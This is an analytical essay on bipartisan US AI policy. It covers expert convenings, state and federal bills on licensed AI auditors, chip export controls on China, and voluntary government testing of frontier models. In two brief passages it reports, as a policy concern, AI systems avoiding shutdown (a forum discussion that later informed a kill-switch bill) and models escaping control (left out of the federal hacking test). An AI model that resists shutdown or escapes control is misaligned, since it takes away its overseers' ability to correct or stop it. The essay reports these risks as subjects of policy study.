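The idea of a classified test bed came from a panel on frontier laboratories. One speaker proposed that the government host a secure facility where it could examine models' capabilities and risks. She noted that the government has information that companies lack, such as threat intelligence. Another speaker wanted third-party testing that built on the work of the AI Safety Institute and its foreign counterparts. He also wanted to test foreign models, to establish shared facts before anyone decided whether some capabilities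 warranted mandatory testing before release.

The workshop on security went into the most detail. Its participants thought that laboratories' defences were too weak to stop a capable state such as China or Russia. They expected American AI to become a top target for foreign intelligence services within five years, both for theft and for sabotage, including hidden backdoors. Their proposals relied mainly on incentives and cooperation:

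- **Contracts.** A company seeking government contracts for large-scale training would accept break-in tests by the NSA, a programme against insider threats, and checks on its suppliers. In return it might get faster research contracts.
- **Clearances.** The government would create a limited security clearance for laboratory staff, possibly open to carefully vetted foreigners. It would also speed up full clearances for a few senior people, such as the head of research and the chief information security officer.
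- **Shared intelligence.** Cleared staff would receive classified briefings every quarter and have a secure network for exchanging warnings with the government.

This approach needs no new regulator, which should make it easier for Republicans to accept. One participant said that only government contracts had ever made companies take the security of their own assets seriously. But contracts bind only the companies that want government business. Another participant objected that some companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so there is nothing to steal.

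#### Where guests split

Guests disagreed over whether Washington should direct private companies as it has done in national crises. Some thought China's ability to plan and coordinate gave it an advantage. One panellist said he was terrified of private corporations having human-level AI, and that the government should put the frontier laboratories on contract and compel them to take certain actions. Yet according to the summary, guests also "called for a government-run campaign like the Apollo Program". Perhaps they distinguished between inspiring a national effort and commanding one, or perhaps only some of them made this call.

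Participants all wanted more skilled workers but disagreed about immigration. Some wanted to make it easier to hire from abroad, and one recalled that the United States had brought over Germans to build its rockets. Others wanted to find and train talent in American schools first. According to the notes, the issue quickly became partisan, with one participant accusing Democrats of holding back skilled immigration as a bargaining chip.

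Participants in the workshop on law disagreed about who should pay when AI causes harm. Some thought the user should normally be liable. A lawyer whose firm uses AI to evaluate contracts replied that lawyers cannot judge such a system, and would stop using it if they were liable for its mistakes.

#### The obstacles guests named

Several guests thought Congress lacked interest and clear requests more than it lacked ideas. A speaker who had watched Washington deal with blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, said the hardest part was getting members interested at all. He advised finding one or two members who would make AI their own issue. In the security workshop, someone complained that experts talk to legislators in the abstract and never tell them what to do.

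Other obstacles were political. One participant said that many measures could win a majority in Congress but never do, because "nobody's willing to fracture their coalition". A panellist on Washington policy explained that the right would not accept expanding government, so any proposal would have to fit something the government already does. He suggested treating AI as one more military technology. He added that Congress can act very quickly in a crisis, but he did not expect anything from the AI community to create that urgency.

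One member of his panel correctly predicted that Trump would repeal Biden's executive order on his first day. Another expected the new administration to get rid of the government's AI institutes, but the American one survived under a new name and kept much the same work.

### What the 2026 meeting added

Fathom held its second meeting on 2–4 February 2026, for more than 150 people. Fathom's event page, *The Ashby Workshops*, lists nearly 50 guests. They include two Trump officials (Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, and Jonathan Berry, the Labor Department's solicitor), Buchanan from Biden's White House, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None of the listed guests is a serving member of Congress.

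This time the organisers recorded a direct disagreement between the parties. People who had worked on AI in Biden's and Trump's White Houses agreed about what was at stake but not about how much risk to accept, according to Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026). One argued that AI was likely to keep improving and that this justified acting early, for instance through export controls. The other wanted policy to stay flexible because the technology could develop in several directions. Their disagreement stemmed from different views on whether America's advantage comes from controlling AI or from spreading it.

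Guests also played the two sides in a simulated negotiation between the United States and China. They concluded that the best time for diplomacy may be when the United States has a technological advantage, because China then has the most to gain from negotiating. They also found that they could not negotiate abroad without first agreeing at home on what they wanted from AI. A simulation with invited guests is weak evidence of how Beijing would behave, but the second finding describes a real problem, because an American negotiator cannot promise much if the other political party is likely to cancel it.

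Fathom singled out child safety and fraud as areas where the parties agreed and harm was already happening. It also recommended that the country build "independent verification infrastructure", meaning the licensed private auditors it had been promoting for about a year.

### How other convenings compare

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had the strongest claim to speak for both parties. Congress created it in 2018 through the NDAA, the annual defence policy bill. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on each of six congressional committees appointed one commissioner apiece, and the defence and commerce secretaries appointed three more. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. After a federal court ruled in 2020 that its meetings had to be open to the public, it worked under more scrutiny than a private convening. Its *Final Report*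 (2021) included draft legislation that committees could copy into a bill.

In the autumn of 2023, Democratic senators Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young held the Senate's AI Insight Forums, nine closed-door sessions with executives, researchers, union leaders and advocates. At the first, Schumer asked a very general question, whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone present raised a hand. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Elizabeth Warren both attacked the decision to let technology executives advise senators in private, an early sign of the populist coalition that Castro describes.

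The four senators published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a roadmap that mostly encouraged committees to consider legislation. They left open the hardest question, when testing before release should be compulsory, and asked for a framework that would specify this.

Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024) for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. Zelikow worked for both Presidents Bush, Cuéllar for Obama and Matheny for Biden. The paper urged the government to develop its own ability to assess the worst dangers from frontier AI and to prepare defences with its allies. Signing a joint text is stronger evidence of agreement than attending a resort meeting with 180 guests, but this paper shows only that like-minded people from different administrations could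 agree.

The Federation of American Scientists' events were the least clearly cross-party. About 80 people attended its forum at the Capitol on 18 September 2025, which dealt with artificial general intelligence, AI that can match skilled people at most intellectual work. The summary of the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) names two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, both Democrats. The same two spoke at a dinner before the cyber roundtable that July. Republicans may have attended either event without being named, but the public record does not show that the parties agreed, and the federation does not claim that they did. It presents its policy options for discussion and says that no participant necessarily endorses them.

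| Convening | Who chose the participants | Parties on the public record | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021 | Leading members of both parties in Congress, and two cabinet secretaries | Both, by law | Detailed recommendations with draft legislation |
| Senate AI Insight Forums, 2023 | Two Democratic and two Republican senators | Both, among the organisers | A roadmap for committees |
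| Hoover report, 2024 | The four authors | Former officials from administrations of both parties | A jointly signed essay |
| Ashby Workshops, 2025 and 2026 | Fathom | Both, mainly former and serving officials | Organisers' summaries of what guests said |
| Federation of American Scientists events, 2025 | The federation and the Future of Life Institute | Two members of Congress, both Democrats | Options that no participant had to endorse |

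These bodies made similar recommendations, but some of the same people took part in several of them. Matheny sat on the national commission, co-wrote the Hoover report and attended Ashby in 2025. Cuéllar co-wrote the Hoover report and was on the guest list at Ashby both years. Schmidt chaired the commission, spoke at the Senate forums and co-wrote the Hoover report. The similar recommendations may therefore reflect this overlap rather than many people reaching the same conclusion.

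Expert agreement can also go out of date. At the July 2025 roundtable, participants broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative", though they expected this to change and warned that models were becoming better at acting on their own. The Federation of American Scientists published its account of the meeting in January 2026. By about three months after that, nine months after the roundtable, Claude Mythos Preview was finding thousands of unknown flaws in common software.

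### From a workshop to a statute

#### Independent verification organisations

Fathom says that the 2025 Ashby meeting led to "launching and advancing" the model of independent verification organisations. The idea is older. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set the safety outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to choose and pay one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to check companies, under government supervision.

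Clark attended Ashby in 2025, where the workshop on law discussed a semi-private watchdog similar to FINRA, the industry body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The idea appealed partly for political reasons. "In this political climate you cannot stand up a new regulator, period", one participant said. Fathom reports that "some" guests suggested such a body, which is well short of a consensus. The meeting probably did more to find allies for the idea than to invent it.

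Fathom then promoted the model in several states. Ball, whose scheme of licensed auditors is similar, became a policy fellow at Fathom. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced Senate Bill 813 in 2025. An early version would have given developers a defence against some lawsuits if an approved private body had certified them. This was meant to encourage certification without requiring it, but critics saw it as a way for companies to buy protection from lawsuits by people they harmed.

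Governor Gavin Newsom signed a revised bill on 9 September 2026, along with its companion, Assembly Bill 1405, by another Democrat, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes two tiers. From 2029, the first requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law to register with the state, keep records for ten years, and avoid conflicts of interest. For instance, an auditor may not assign someone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company within the past year. The second, higher tier is voluntary and consists of independent verification organisations with a state credential.

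The laws regulate auditors much more than they regulate AI companies. Developers don't need an audit to do business in California, though having one may help reduce their liability. Bauer-Kahan said that industry cannot be left to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, but her law still lets companies assess themselves if they forgo the possible liability benefit. Newsom may want to go further. Nine days after signing the laws, he issued an order that brought some deadlines forward by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

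The bills divided the industry. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported them, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards had settled. The bills were a weak test of cross-party agreement, because the governor and the two legislators who wrote them are Democrats, and Democrats hold large majorities in both chambers of the state legislature.

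The federal bill is a better test of the idea, which won a sponsor from each party. In 2025 a panellist at Ashby named Jay Obernolte as one of the members of Congress who were "sneaky good" on AI. A year and a half later, he and Trahan included independent verification organisations in their FRONTIER Act. The idea has not become federal law, mainly because the sponsors disagree about what should happen to state laws, a question the private-auditor model does not settle.

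#### Research money and chip factories

The national commission's proposals were easier to enact because Congress had asked for them. Legislators put several of its early recommendations into the NDAA for 2021, a must-pass bill. The commission also called for federal incentives to manufacture advanced chips in the United States. Congress funded them in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, with votes from 17 Republican senators and 24 House Republicans. The commission was only partly responsible, because legislators had introduced a chip bill before its final report, and a chip shortage during the pandemic had shown voters the effects of depending on foreign factories.

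The commission's proposal to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 did less well. The four senators, senior members of both parties, repeated the figure in their 2024 roadmap, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without providing the money. Chip factories promised jobs in particular states, whereas research funding had to compete with other spending each year.

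#### Testing and coordination

Classified testing is now federal policy. Biden's memorandum ordered it two and a half months before the first Ashby meeting, so Ashby did not start it. Trump's June 2026 order also relies on classified tests and adds a voluntary period of early access for the government. Presidents of both parties have therefore adopted roughly what the panellist wanted, but Congress has not written it into law, so a later president could abandon it.

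Participants at the September 2025 forum discussed a hub to coordinate the government's work on advanced AI, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from different agencies. The Super Intelligence Force that Trump announced in October 2026 also has a coordinating role, but that may be a coincidence. The forum also discussed AI systems that avoid being shut down. Lieu, one of the two Democrats there, later co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, though the Hugging Face breach was the more immediate reason for the bill.

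### Low-regret measures

Many of these proposals are for low-regret measures, which are worthwhile under most views of how large the risks of AI are, so people can adopt them without first settling that question. At the 2025 Ashby meeting, one speaker listed 12 steps that he thought had low costs whether superintelligence was imminent or progress was about to stall. They included crisis exercises, security clearances for outside experts, more intelligence on foreign AI, better security at laboratories, and tighter export controls on chips. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' September forum spoke of "no-regrets" actions in the same sense. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* describes a two-day meeting in July 2026 at which 46 leaders mapped two very different AI scenarios and looked for actions worth taking in either.

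An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose an AI disaster would cause a loss of 1,000, in whatever unit one likes, and a proposed measure would avert a tenth of that loss. If *p* is the probability of the disaster without the measure, the expected benefit is

*p* × 0.1 × 1,000 = 100*p*.

The measure is worth its cost *c* if the probability *p* is greater than *c*/100. One legislator might put *p* at 1 percent and another at 20 percent.

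| Legislator's estimate of *p* | Expected benefit | Measure costs 0.5 | Measure costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 20% | 20 | Accepts | Accepts |

If the measure costs 0.5, the threshold is half a percent and both legislators vote yes, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 20. If it costs 5, the threshold is 5 percent and only the more worried legislator votes yes. A cheaper version of the measure would get both votes now, while experts could spend years trying to narrow the gap between the estimates.

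Besides the cost to the country, a legislator has to consider the political damage from angering party leaders or donors. If the first legislator weighs that damage as equal to another 5 in cost, the threshold for voting for the cheap measure rises to 5.5 percent and the agreement disappears. The Ashby participant described this coalition problem, which experts and former officials at a convening are likely to underestimate because they do not have to face a primary election.

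The reasoning fails altogether when people disagree about whether a measure helps or harms. Suppose one legislator thinks that licensing new frontier models would avert a tenth of the loss, while another thinks it would slow American developers, let China take the lead, and increase the loss by a tenth. For the second legislator, the expected benefit is –100*p*, which is –1 if the probability is 1 percent and –20 if it is 20 percent, so evidence that AI is more dangerous would strengthen their opposition. Reducing the measure's cost would not win their vote, because they would reject it even if it were free.

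Most legislators are probably unsure whether the measure would help. If *q* is a legislator's confidence that it helps, and the alternative is that it does equal harm, the expected benefit becomes 100*p*(2*q* – 1). If that benefit must exceed 0.5 to justify the measure, a legislator who sees a 20 percent chance of disaster needs just over 51 percent confidence that the measure helps, while one who sees a 1 percent chance needs more than 75 percent. Doubt about whether a measure helps or harms can therefore stop even one that needs only a small expected benefit, and the legislators who were least worried about disaster are the first to reject it.

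The Ashby speaker's list contained both sorts of measure. Few people think that a crisis exercise or a security clearance makes a disaster more likely. Export controls are more disputed. A year later, the former officials disagreed over whether America gains more by controlling AI or by spreading it. Someone who favors spreading it may consider chip controls harmful, however small the burden they impose. This may be why convenings agree much more readily on planning, staffing and information than on rules that change what companies can build or sell.

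### Agreement without shared reasons

Low-regret reasoning deals with people who disagree about probabilities, while the legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied people who disagree about principles in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). He observed that judges often agree on the result of a case but disagree about why it is right. People may likewise agree to protect endangered species because they value nature for its own sake, because they expect useful medicines, or because of their religion. They can act together as long as nobody insists on agreeing on the reason first.

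Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied this to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), which addressed the feud between researchers who work on AI's present harms and those who fear catastrophe later. They argued that both groups want many of the same policies, and that each loses influence by treating the other as a rival. In the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, a group worried about extinction joined consumer and family organisations, which is roughly the kind of cooperation Stix and Maas had in mind.

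Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires in practice. The strongest consensus at Ashby was of this kind. Guests agreed that the United States should lead in AI, but that principle left open whether to sell chips to China, license models, or admit more foreign engineers. Legislators must agree on a particular measure to pass it, even if they disagree about the theory behind it.

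Even then, supporters' different reasons tend to divide them when somebody has to write the details. One member of Congress may support independent verification to prevent a mass-casualty attack, and another to replace a patchwork of state rules with a single check. They can sponsor the same bill until they have to decide whether it overrides a stricter state law. The first will want to keep the state law, but if it survives, the second will lose the main reason for supporting the bill.

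## Why did limits on AI chip exports to China win support in both parties?

Republicans and Democrats in Congress have come closer to a law on chip exports than on any other major question about frontier AI. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the NDAA for fiscal 2027. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that his was the last approval negotiators needed, after those of the leaders of both chambers. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

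A year earlier, the Senate had added a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, to the same annual bill, but negotiators removed it. Any explanation of the 2026 agreement also has to account for its removal.

### Why chips are a point of control

Companies train and run frontier models on graphics processing units, chips that do many calculations at once. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that the United States and its allies control each stage of making these chips. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design them; partners such as TSMC in Taiwan manufacture them; and American, Japanese and Dutch firms build the machines used to make them. If these few governments cooperate, they can limit how many advanced chips a rival buys or makes.

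China's chips perform worse than Nvidia's, but its larger problem is that it cannot make enough of them. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, calls this "the central bottleneck" that keeps China from overtaking the United States in AI. Some Chinese scientists agree. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave a Chinese company at most a 20 percent chance of leading the world in AI within five years, mainly because of the shortage of computing power.

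Chips are also easier to define in law than frontier models, because a statute can set limits on processing power and memory bandwidth that anyone can compare with a product's specifications. But companies can design around a fixed limit, as Nvidia did when it made the H20 chip to fall below the American threshold. Chinese developers can also rent computing power from data centres in Singapore or Malaysia without importing chips. Sponsors of the current bills tried to close both gaps.

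### What each bill would do

#### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote the GAIN AI Act to put American buyers first. A chipmaker would have had to fill its outstanding domestic orders before exporting to China, and could not have given foreign customers better prices, according to Briefly's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*. Supporters complained that American start-ups were waiting in line behind Chinese technology giants. A legislator could therefore vote for the bill to help American business, without having any view on how dangerous Chinese AI might become.

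#### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. The text that his House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January divides chips into two tiers. The Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence to sell the most powerful ones, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba. For the H200, which is one generation older than Blackwell, the bill copies the procedure for major arms sales:

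1. A chipmaker applies to the Commerce Department for a licence.
2. The department notifies the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days during the summer recess.
3. Within that time Congress can block the sale by joint resolution, subject to the president's veto.

Members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales, Khawam writes, and none has stopped a sale. He thinks the informal stage matters more, when the State Department shows proposed sales to the committees in confidence before formally notifying them. The department generally waits if a chairman or the senior member of the other party objects. If Commerce did the same for chips, the minority party would gain some influence over individual sales, which may be part of the bill's appeal to both parties.

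The House text also covers chips like the H20. Its outright ban would apply to any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that met the processing limits for the lower tier. The bill would cancel existing licences for covered chips and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. But it would exempt trusted American cloud companies from some licensing when they install chips in friendly countries. This exemption gives people who want to spread American AI abroad a reason to support a bill that restricts exports.

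Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts Democrat, led the push for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate, where the bill became easier for the president to accept. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presents the bill as an 18-month extension of Trump's own ban on the most advanced chips. Before approving sales of less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sales would not reduce American supply, break existing rules on who may use the chips, or let unauthorised parties use them remotely. The supply condition revives the central idea of the GAIN AI Act.

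Lau and colleagues described a revised text from November as a permanent ban. Eastland later wrote that the version in the December agreement blocks Blackwell-level chips for at least 18 months. That version also aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. Negotiators have not published the text, so it is unclear whether Congress would get 30 days to block individual licences or only receive the department's certification.

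#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, led in the Senate by Arkansas Republican Tom Cotton, would have the Commerce Department require exported advanced chips to include a way of revealing diversion. Exporters would have to notify the government if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). In the version Eastland describes, the department could require either location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring.

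Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking chips was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to install software that can track the chips' location for government audits. This makes it harder for the industry to claim that tracking cannot work. But tracking chips in a cooperative data centre is much easier than tracking smuggled ones, and nobody has shown that the software would still work if someone tried to disable it.

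#### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch introduced the Senate bill with Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim. The Commerce and State departments would first negotiate with the allied countries that supply chipmaking equipment. If those countries did not adopt matching controls, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies.

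ASML, a Dutch firm that expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, probably has the most at stake. The Dutch government objected to the bill on its behalf. An earlier version would have barred ASML from servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already own, but the December version allows servicing with American permission. This bill depends more on foreign cooperation than the other two, and its sponsors appear to have made it somewhat less demanding for that reason.

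### From the GAIN AI Act to the December agreement

In 2025 the Senate voted 77–20 for a defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act. Nvidia then led a lobbying campaign against the act with White House support, and House and Senate negotiators dropped the act from the bill. Senator Jim Banks later said that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose him. MeriTalk reported that the final text still restricted American investment in advanced technologies produced in China and other adversarial nations.

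Trump's policy had changed several times. In April 2025 his administration announced a ban on sales of the H20 chip to China, then reversed it a few months later. In December it went further and agreed to allow sales of the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, subject to a 25 percent tariff. Under a January 2026 Commerce Department rule, officials would review each licence application for these chips instead of presuming denial. Exporters had to certify that their Chinese customers ran checks to keep the chips from the Chinese military, and they could ship to China no more than half as many of each chip as they sold in the United States.

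House Republicans responded to the H200 decision within weeks. Mast introduced his bill on 19 December. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reports that the first draft covered any processor at least as capable as the H20. Shortly before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill on social media within a two-day period. Khawam notes that they used similar phrases and that two made the same typing error. Nobody has established who paid for the campaign, if anyone did, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to it.

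The committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January and a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March. According to a news report on the website of the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), it had advanced versions of all three bills by mid-July, and the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes that the committee leaders agree to add together, was to include them too. The House passed its own defence bill without comparable provisions, as Kasanmascheff reported, and the Senate's version then stalled until after the November elections.

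Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

On 19 November, Mast released Commerce Department licensing records. They showed that by 11 May officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. Lau and colleagues report that none of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. The records are therefore good evidence of what the administration was prepared to allow, but they do not show that China received the chips.

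Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he regretfully believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In November 2025 he had told an interviewer that the company had found "no diversion" (Engadget, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*). He maintains that Nvidia never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer who would divert them, and that he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy. Scott approved the three bills shortly before the hearing began.

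### The cases for and against selling

David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, made the main strategic case for selling chips to China. He argued that the United States keeps some leverage over Chinese AI if it runs on American chips, whereas a ban drives Chinese companies to Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Those suppliers did gain market share while the controls were in force. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says the strongest argument against the hawks is that a protected home market lets Huawei build up its production, improve its chips and perhaps set global standards.

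Supporters of sales also argue that the revenue helps pay for the next generation of American chips. H200 sales in China have contributed little so far, making up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call. Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October. The potential market is much larger, and Khawam estimates that a ban on future generations would cost chipmakers tens of billions of dollars.

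Beijing's behaviour weakens the argument about dependence. The Chinese government told domestic companies not to buy the H20, then told them to pause H200 orders. It later gave some of them conditional approval while reportedly requiring them to buy Chinese chips as well. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media that "the purpose of importing is to catch up better". If officials in Beijing share his view, they will use American chips for as long as they need them while continuing to support Huawei.

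The refusals to buy are also a problem for opponents of sales, because a licence does little harm if nobody uses it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations replies that the refusals are almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. He may be right, since Chinese developers are so short of computing power, but the H200 sales that worried Congress had barely happened.

Khawam writes that the January rule would let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice as many as he says its own factories were expected to make in 2026. On those figures, China's supply of new chips for the year would have roughly tripled if Chinese buyers had bought every chip the rule allowed.

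It would also have been hard to control who used the chips. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security found that officials would struggle to verify exporters' certifications, because buyers can redirect chips once they are inside China. They also said the most likely buyers have documented relationships with the Chinese military. Gregory Allen, who worked on AI weapons at the Defense Department, said in NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026) that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had already reached China. Some of them, he said, were at military research organisations. Nvidia has said that the Chinese military has not bought its chips. Both statements could be true if the military got the chips through intermediaries.

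Supporters of chip sales to China say smuggling proves that controls leak and that tighter ones may leak too, while hawks say it proves the need for tracking. Smuggling alone proves neither, because a count of smuggled chips does not show how many more China would have bought legally. Chinese scientists' continuing complaints of a shortage are better evidence, since there would be no shortage if smugglers could easily meet the demand.

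The controls therefore seem to slow China now, but it is much less clear whether they will still help the United States in ten years, when Huawei may have used its protected market to catch up. Earlier controls on satellite exports are a cautionary example. In the defence bill for fiscal 1999, Congress responded to worries about technology reaching China by treating commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes. American manufacturers later blamed the change for lost foreign sales, and Congress relaxed it in the defence bill for fiscal 2013. Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman and the author of *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, is among those who want this year's defence bill to pass without the chip provisions.

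### What explains the agreement?

Five explanations are common: both parties call China an adversary, chips are tangible, the government already licenses exports, Congress has to pass the defence bill, and Huang's scandal embarrassed the opponents. The first four were equally true when the GAIN AI Act failed, so they can't explain the support on their own.

| Condition | GAIN AI Act, late 2025 | Three bills, December 2026 |
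|---|---|---|
| A named adversary | Present | Present |
| A concrete object to regulate | Present | Present |
| An existing licensing system | Present | Present |
| A must-pass bill | Present | Present |
| H200 sales approved by the administration | Not yet | Present |
| A scandal at Nvidia | Absent | Present |
| A Congress about to change hands | Absent | Present |

Having China as a shared adversary helps explain why so many members voted for the bills. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Scott saying at the December hearing that senators were "of one mind" on national security. But members who agree on the adversary can still disagree about which measure to support.

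Because the limits applied to a physical product, it was easier for Warren and Scott to agree on where chips should go without agreeing on how Washington should treat the companies that use them at home. In her opening statement, Warren said that she wanted to "rein in unlimited development" of AI, while Scott wanted American companies to lead the world. Warren added that nobody she had met in either party, whatever their views on AI regulation in general, wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

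The licensing system left the two parties fewer details to negotiate. Congress did not have to create an agency or decide what makes a model safe, and most of the new duties fall on a few companies that make chips or the equipment for them. AI developers have less reason to object, since they compete with Chinese firms that would use the exported chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared selling such chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". But the industry was divided. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include OpenAI and Google as well as Nvidia, led a September letter urging Congress to leave the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill.

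Attaching the measures to a must-pass bill made a presidential veto less likely. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump wants more defence spending and money for the Iran war, so he will have to sign the bill with almost anything in it. West is probably right, but Trump did veto the defence bill for fiscal 2021, and Congress overrode him. Negotiators can also remove a measure before the bill reaches the president, as they did with the GAIN AI Act.

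The cross-party support predated the scandal. Both recorded committee votes took place at least seven months before it, and the three bills were already bound for the Senate's defence package in July. The scandal probably changed the last stage of negotiation, when the White House usually lobbies for final edits and when the GAIN AI Act had been dropped. In November the House speaker, Mike Johnson, saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called new limits highly probable. A year earlier, according to The Business Times, most Republicans had stayed quiet when the administration cleared the H200 sales. Nvidia also had less credibility in arguing against the bills.

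The scandal's effect is hard to isolate because other things changed at about the same time. Republican leaders had a reason to settle the terms before Democrats took over in January. Mast's records gave members a specific number of chips to object to. The bills had also moved closer to Trump's stated position. He has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China, so he has less reason to fight a ban on selling them there. The softer text could have passed without the scandal, or the scandal might have been enough to pass a harsher one.

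### Congress against the White House

The main division over chips has been between Congress and the White House. When a social media post described the AI OVERWATCH Act as an assault on presidential authority, Sacks reposted it with the word "Correct". But a Republican chairman introduced the bill, and most of its sponsors were Republicans, though BillTrack50 also lists Democrats such as Gregory Meeks and Brad Sherman as cosponsors.

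The administration is divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly led criticism of how Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick enforces the export controls, although the White House has publicly backed Lutnick. In November the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the Commerce Department to issue a rule requiring licences for some overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The Republican-led Senate Banking Committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he declines to appear on 17 December.

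Democrats and Republicans could vote together on chip limits while still criticizing each other. In September Schumer said that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race". A White House spokesman answered that Democrats had done nothing while Biden let critical technologies flow overseas. Banks promotes his bill as reinforcing the president's policy. Democrats can support the AI OVERWATCH Act as a rebuke to Trump, and Republicans as an endorsement of him.

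Congress has clear constitutional authority to restrict chip exports, since the Constitution gives it power over foreign commerce and presidents control exports only because Congress has delegated that power to them. Enforcement is less certain, because Trump's officials would still decide individual licences, write the rules on tracking and negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese governments, and both parties say that the export-control agency lacks experts. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026 and the 18-month minimum period starts then, the ban on the most advanced chips could end in about June 2028, seven months before he leaves office.

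## Why is it hard to agree on a federal law for testing frontier models?

A federal testing law for frontier models would have to create a new system, whereas Congress could build its chip bills on a licensing system that the Commerce Department already ran. The law would also have to apply that new system to American companies at home and decide what happens to state laws that already cover some of the same issues. Without such a law, federal officials examine new models mainly by asking developers for access.

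### The voluntary route

Trump's June order, Executive Order 14409, deals only with models' hacking ability. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of that ability and design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development passes the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners" chosen jointly with officials. Part of the aim is to strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers have the same tool.

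The order gives officials no power to delay a release, even if the test results are alarming. One clause bars reading the section as authority for mandatory licensing or approval. The test also doesn't cover biological weapons or models that escape control. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, lead the work, while NIST, the parent of CAISI, only advises.

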